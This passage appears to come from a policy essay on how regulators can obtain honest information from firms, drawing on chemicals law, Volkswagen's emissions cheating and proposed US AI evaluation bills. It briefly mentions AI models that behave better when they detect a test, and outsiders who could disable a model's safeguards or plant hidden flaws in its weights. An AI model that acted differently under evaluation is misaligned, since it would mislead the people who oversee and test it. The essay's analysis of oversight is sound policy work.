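The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, took effect in 2007. Its central rule, "no data, no market", prohibits companies from making or importing a tonne or more of a substance a year until they have registered it and supplied safety information. Before REACH, companies could keep selling about 100,000 older chemicals without testing them. Governments had to find the dangerous ones, and put only 141 on their priority lists. By the last main registration deadline, in 2018, companies had registered more than 20,000 substances.

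The rule makes withholding expensive, because a company that submits nothing cannot sell the product.

Companies still choose who runs the studies and how to interpret them, and many of the files were poor. German government scientists reported in 2018 that about a third of the files they reviewed on high-volume chemicals fell short on at least one required kind of data. The European Chemicals Agency at first had to check only 5 per cent of files, and the EU later raised that minimum to 20 per cent. More checking is the natural answer to poor files, but it requires staff who can judge the studies.

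A bill from US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would impose similar duties on AI developers. It would require them to submit the most powerful models for government testing before release, in a programme run by the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The senators were still pressing for a vote a year later, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

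*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three further proposals that were before Congress in early December, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act comes closest to "no data, no market", because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive.

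Testing a model just before release comes too late to cover its training and any earlier internal use. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* objects that the bill would not require developers to disclose anything before either stage. (MIRI is a research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence.) Evaluators stationed inside a company could see much more of this work, but they would work beside its employees every day, as Boeing's authorized representatives did, and could come under their influence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits this risk by moving its resident inspectors at power plants to another site after some years.

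The tests that a law would require may also not be ready. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework for relying on evaluation and audit methods that do not yet exist. One answer is to require access and records now and set pass marks later, since testers can hardly develop good methods without models to try them on. If Congress demanded pass marks at once, the regulator would probably have to borrow the developers' own tests, much like the bank supervisors who had to use banks' estimates of their own risk.

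### Making false reports expensive

A regulator can compel a firm to report, but the firm may report falsely. In the cheap-talk model, the car makers faced no penalty for exaggerating. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. This could be a fine, the effort of falsifying records, or a dislike of lying.

Suppose a firm that reports needing time m when it needs t faces a penalty of k(m − t)², where k sets its severity. At k = 1, overstating the time needed by six months hurts the firm as much as a deadline six months earlier or later than it wants.

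The regulator expects some exaggeration and subtracts it, so each extra month the firm claims wins it one extra month. If the deadline is currently correct, it falls short of the firm's ideal by the bias b, and a slightly later one is worth 2b to the firm for each unit of delay. If the firm is already exaggerating by e, the same step adds 2ke to its penalty. It stops where the two are equal:

e = b/k.

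Firms that need very little time exaggerate less than this. No firm can claim more than 120 months, so those that need the longest all claim the maximum and the regulator cannot tell them apart. The table gives the results when the car makers want six extra months (b = 0.05).

| Severity of penalty k | Usual exaggeration | Cases the regulator cannot tell apart | Regulator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
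| 0 (cheap talk) | no fixed amount | all those within each of three categories | 0.016 |
| 0.25 | 24 months | the longest 24 months | 0.0007 |
| 1 | 6 months | the longest 8 months | 0.00003 |
| 4 | 1.5 months | the longest 2 months | below 0.000001 |

Even the mildest of these penalties removes most of the loss. It also leaves the public better off than letting the car makers set the deadline, which results in a public loss of 0.0025. In his leading example, Kartik finds that once a biased expert loses enough by lying, a decision maker can do better by asking for the expert's advice than by letting the expert decide, however far apart their interests are. The firm benefits too. At k = 1 its expected loss is about 0.005, compared with 0.018 under cheap talk, although it is still penalised for exaggerations that mislead nobody.

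How much a firm exaggerates depends on the penalty it expects. A fine that would give k = 1 if the regulator caught every false report gives k = 0.25 if it catches one in four, which raises the usual exaggeration from 6 months to 24. Cutting an agency's inspectors therefore makes its fines a weaker deterrent, even if the law stays the same.

The harder problem with penalties is that someone has to establish the truth afterwards. A regulator can eventually see how long the car makers took, but not how quickly they could have done it. Chemical companies met the vinyl chloride limit years early, partly thanks to a process nobody had foreseen, so a penalty for their pessimism might have punished an honest mistake. Penalties therefore work much better for records, such as deaths or test results, than for forecasts.

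Often a regulator can check a report only against the firm's own standard, such as an internal model or checklist. Bertomeu (2026), in *Private Languages*, extends the theory to this case. Small reporting costs can still make reports very informative, but enforcing them can also pass on the standard's errors. An AI developer that truthfully reports that its model passed a badly designed internal test has complied fully but told the regulator little. Bertomeu also finds that both sides do better with informal talk alone when their interests are close enough.

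California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine for a single violation is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover, at least 15 times that share, and its fines also cover incomplete answers to the Commission's requests.

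Rules on what firms tell regulators need to cover omissions, because a firm can do great harm without stating anything false. When Eli Lilly applied to sell its drug Oraflex in the United States, it left out deaths among patients overseas. As Coglianese and colleagues recount, the drug reportedly caused about 50 deaths in the United States, and the company later pleaded guilty.

Omissions are also hard to detect. American law requires chemical companies to give the EPA their studies of toxic substances, with fines of up to $25,000 a day for failing to do so. When the EPA offered a five-year amnesty, companies handed over 11,000 old studies they had never disclosed. Some companies said the rules had been unclear.

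Heavy penalties may lead companies to say as little as possible and have lawyers check every word. SB 53's good-faith exemption partly addresses this problem, as does the EPA's amnesty, which gave companies a safe way to report what they had previously failed to disclose. But if an agency offers amnesties often, companies will hold back their studies and wait for the next one.

### Measuring without the firm's help

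In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on American roads. The group expected clean results that it could use to argue for better cars in Europe. The engineers fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them through cities, on motorways and up hills. A BMW mostly stayed within the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. A Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and a Passat by 5 to 20 times, yet both passed when California's air regulator tested them in its laboratory.

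Volkswagen wrote software that turned the emission controls fully on when it detected the laboratory test and turned them down on the road. Regulators could check the company's claims by running the official test themselves, but Volkswagen knew exactly what that test involved. Independent measurement works best when the firm cannot predict it. AI testers have a similar problem if a model behaves better when it detects a test.

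Outside engineers found the discrepancy through road tests, but regulators had to use their power to keep cars off the market to make Volkswagen explain it. After the test results appeared in May 2014, the company blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December it announced a recall that was supposed to fix the problem. California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found that they still polluted too much. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its diesel cars for the next model year.

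The study cost less than $100,000, a tiny fraction of the billions that Volkswagen later paid. It was cheap because anyone could rent the cars, the legal limit was clear and the instruments already existed. AISI's budget of nearly $90 million a year is a better guide to the cost of building expertise where the methods are new. Spending more does not guarantee success. The FDA's laboratory made no progress with cigarettes because it was looking for evidence of a manufacturing process that it did not understand.

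A regulator can benefit from in-house expertise without matching an industry's pay or repeating all of its work. Governments can rarely do either, which is the usual argument against building that expertise. In the model of soft capture, a regulator that could measure well gets better figures from firms even when it doesn't measure. Occasional checks also raise the penalty that firms expect for lying. But outsiders can't rent an AI model before its release, so in-house expertise is of little use for early testing without access to the model.

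### Settling the terms before the results are in

Outside testers of AI models currently negotiate much of their access case by case. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the defence think tank RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) describe access decisions as ad hoc and security expectations as inconsistent. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but the code doesn't define "sufficient".

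A developer and a tester could instead agree before the test starts on:

- which version of the model the tester gets, and with which safeguards;
- the minimum number of days, and the results that would extend them;
- when the tester will publish, and what kinds of detail the developer may remove.

Committing in advance to publish mainly reduces softening and selective publication. A tester who has made that commitment isn't choosing to embarrass the developer, so the developer has less reason to retaliate. In the chemical plant example, cutting the chance that a full report ends cooperation from 20 to 5 per cent would lower the threshold for softening from 1.8 years' worth of cooperation to 0.45. Announcing each test when it begins would also make a missing result easy to notice.

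The best evidence that such commitments matter comes from medicine. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large American government-funded trials of treatments for heart disease. A significant benefit on the main outcome was reported in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, compared with 2 of the 25 later trials, whose researchers had to register that outcome in advance. Earlier researchers had more freedom to choose their main outcome after seeing the data. Other things changed over the same period, including the ordinary care that new treatments had to improve on, so registration may not explain the whole fall.

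The main weakness of fixed terms is that a developer that dislikes them can refuse a voluntary test. A refusal is at least conspicuous if several other developers have accepted the same terms. The European Commission could set the terms itself when it uses its power to demand access. Fixed terms could also force a tester to publish details that help attackers, but the agreement can delay the release of those details without giving the developer a veto over the conclusions.

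### Finding someone else who knows

An industry can keep a regulator ignorant only if all its members stay silent. Coglianese and colleagues use a game between two firms to illustrate how easily that silence can break. Each cell of the table gives firm A's gain first and firm B's second.

| | B stays silent | B tells the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | 10, 10 | 0, 9 |
| A tells the regulator | 8, 0 | 4, 6 |

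If each firm expects the other to stay silent, neither gains by talking. But if the regulator can raise B's gain from being the only one to talk from 9 to 11, perhaps by writing a rule that suits B's technology, B does better to talk whatever A does. A can foresee this and will talk too, because it gets 4 if both talk and 0 if only B does. Even without a reward, a firm may talk first if it suspects that its rival has more to gain.

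In the 1970s the makers of aerosol sprays jointly opposed a ban on chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damage the ozone layer. Then S.C. Johnson announced it would stop using them, which showed governments that a ban was feasible. The company had developed water-based propellants 20 years earlier and used chlorofluorocarbons in only a small fraction of its products. Similarly, the American road-safety regulator managed to write a meaningful standard for rating tyres only after the manufacturer Uniroyal submitted its own proposal.

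Employees can also give regulators information that their firms withhold. A tip to New York's attorney general in 2003 led to an investigation of illegal trading in mutual funds and then to new rules. The FDA persuaded current and former tobacco employees to explain what its laboratory could not discover, mostly by promising confidentiality and appealing to their sense of duty. It also read the companies' patent applications, in which they had boasted to another agency about how well they could control nicotine.

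Companies and employees take a risk when they give regulators information. A former executive at a large retailer told Coglianese and colleagues that after the company cooperated with regulators, competitors tried to hold up some of its construction projects. Employees can lose their jobs and struggle to find work elsewhere in the industry. Many proposals therefore include protection for whistleblowers. One is the draft Great American AI Act of June 2026, which *US Federal* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) summarises.

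A second source has its own interests. S.C. Johnson, for example, stood to gain from a ban that hurt its competitors more than the company itself. Coglianese and colleagues suggest comparing what each source says with what it would like the regulator to believe. Firms tend to gain by overstating costs, so if most firms say a rule will be expensive and a similar firm says it will be cheap, the regulator should usually give more weight to the dissenting firm. If the industry says the rule will be expensive and campaigners say it will be cheap, both claims are self-serving, and the regulator can't tell from the disagreement which is right.

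AI developers have some reason to expose one another's faults. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. But developers have much less reason to tell a regulator that the whole industry needs stricter rules. Outside researchers can partly make up for this if they have access.

Auditors could help too, but it matters who pays them. The draft Great American AI Act and the first version of the FRONTIER Act would both require outside audits of leading developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors.

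Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired and paid the people who audited their pollution, and those auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. In a two-year experiment, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues had some factories' auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and checked with repeat measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution.

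### When compulsion and openness reduce what firms volunteer

Coglianese and colleagues warn that demanding information can start a hostile relationship that is hard to repair. They advise regulators to look for a willing source first, and to compel disclosure only when the case is urgent or to confirm what they already suspect. Their warning is a serious objection to the AI bills, because a developer that now lets its engineers help testers might supply only what a new law required.

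Whether a legal duty to disclose leaves a regulator better informed depends on how many firms would have cooperated without it. Suppose a regulator needs to learn 100 facts about each firm. Without the duty, a cooperative firm reveals 80 and a reluctant one reveals 10. With it, every firm reveals 60 and volunteers nothing more. The regulator then learns less on average only if more than about 71 per cent of firms were cooperative. Even in that case the duty may be worth having, because the reluctant firms are probably the more dangerous ones.

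Openness has a similar drawback, because a firm that helps a regulator at a public meeting risks retaliation from the rest of its industry. Public procedures may also produce little new information. Coglianese and colleagues cite a study of 16 proposed rules that agencies changed before finalising them. New evidence from public comments substantially influenced only one, while informal political processes led to changes in 14. Coglianese and colleagues conclude that regulators need some private conversations, and argue that secrecy does not give industry much extra influence because firms will submit favourable information either way.

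That argument is incomplete, because other people can correct errors in favourable information once it is public. For the toxic air pollution rules that Wagner and colleagues studied, public interest groups were almost absent from the talks held before a rule was proposed, so they could not correct industry's claims there. Regulators are therefore safer using private talks to find leads than basing decisions on them.

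Coglianese and colleagues accept much of this. They would still require an agency to justify each rule with evidence on the public record. They also suggest keeping some communications confidential for only three to five years, with audits and penalties to deter abuse. These are sensible compromises, but nobody has measured how much information regulators lose by being open, and the examples that favour secrecy mostly come from agencies that used it well.

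### The security risks of outside access

Opening a model to more people gives thieves and spies more ways to reach it. Hurel and colleagues drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from AI companies, to rate these risks for different kinds of access. Someone who can only send a model questions might collect enough answers to train a partial copy. Someone who can read its weights could steal the whole model, and someone who can change them could disable its safeguards or plant a hidden flaw. Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change weights as the riskiest kind of access overall.

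In one of their examples, Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model in early 2023, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Most of their other examples don't involve testing, and they acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and the ratings only indicative. Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get, supported the project. The project did not cover government regulators, who may have better security than a small testing company but may attract more determined spies.

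Hurel and colleagues propose precautions such as secure computing environments, vetting of testers, and passwords that expire when the work ends, rather than less testing. A developer with a sincere security concern should be willing to allow a demanding test under these precautions, so its response to that offer is better evidence of sincerity than the fact that it raised the concern.

A model's weights are safest from theft when testers work on the developer's own computers, but the developer may then be able to see every question they ask. It could prepare its next model for those questions, much as Volkswagen prepared its cars to pass laboratory emissions tests. Testers can keep some questions secret by using their own secure facilities, but this costs more and increases the risk of theft.

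### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Mechanism it addresses | What it leaves untouched | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compelled data and access | Withholding evidence and refusing tests | Advice nobody can check, the firm's choice of studies, and overload, which it may worsen | Moderate for chemicals, where REACH produced far more data of uneven quality; none yet for the AI bills |
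| Penalties for false or incomplete reports | Exaggeration and, if the law covers it, omission | Sincere mistakes and flawed internal standards | Strong in theory, thin in practice |
| In-house expertise and independent measurement | Reliance on the firm's figures | Access to unreleased products, and softening to keep cooperation | One very clear case in Volkswagen, but no measure of how often it works |
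| Terms fixed in advance | Softened findings and selective publication | Questions that only the firm can answer, and refusal where access is voluntary | Indirect, from medical trials |
| Second sources | Dependence on a single firm, and silence across an industry | Interests that every firm shares, and the sources' own biases | Several good cases for rivals and whistleblowers; strong experimental evidence on how to assign and pay auditors |
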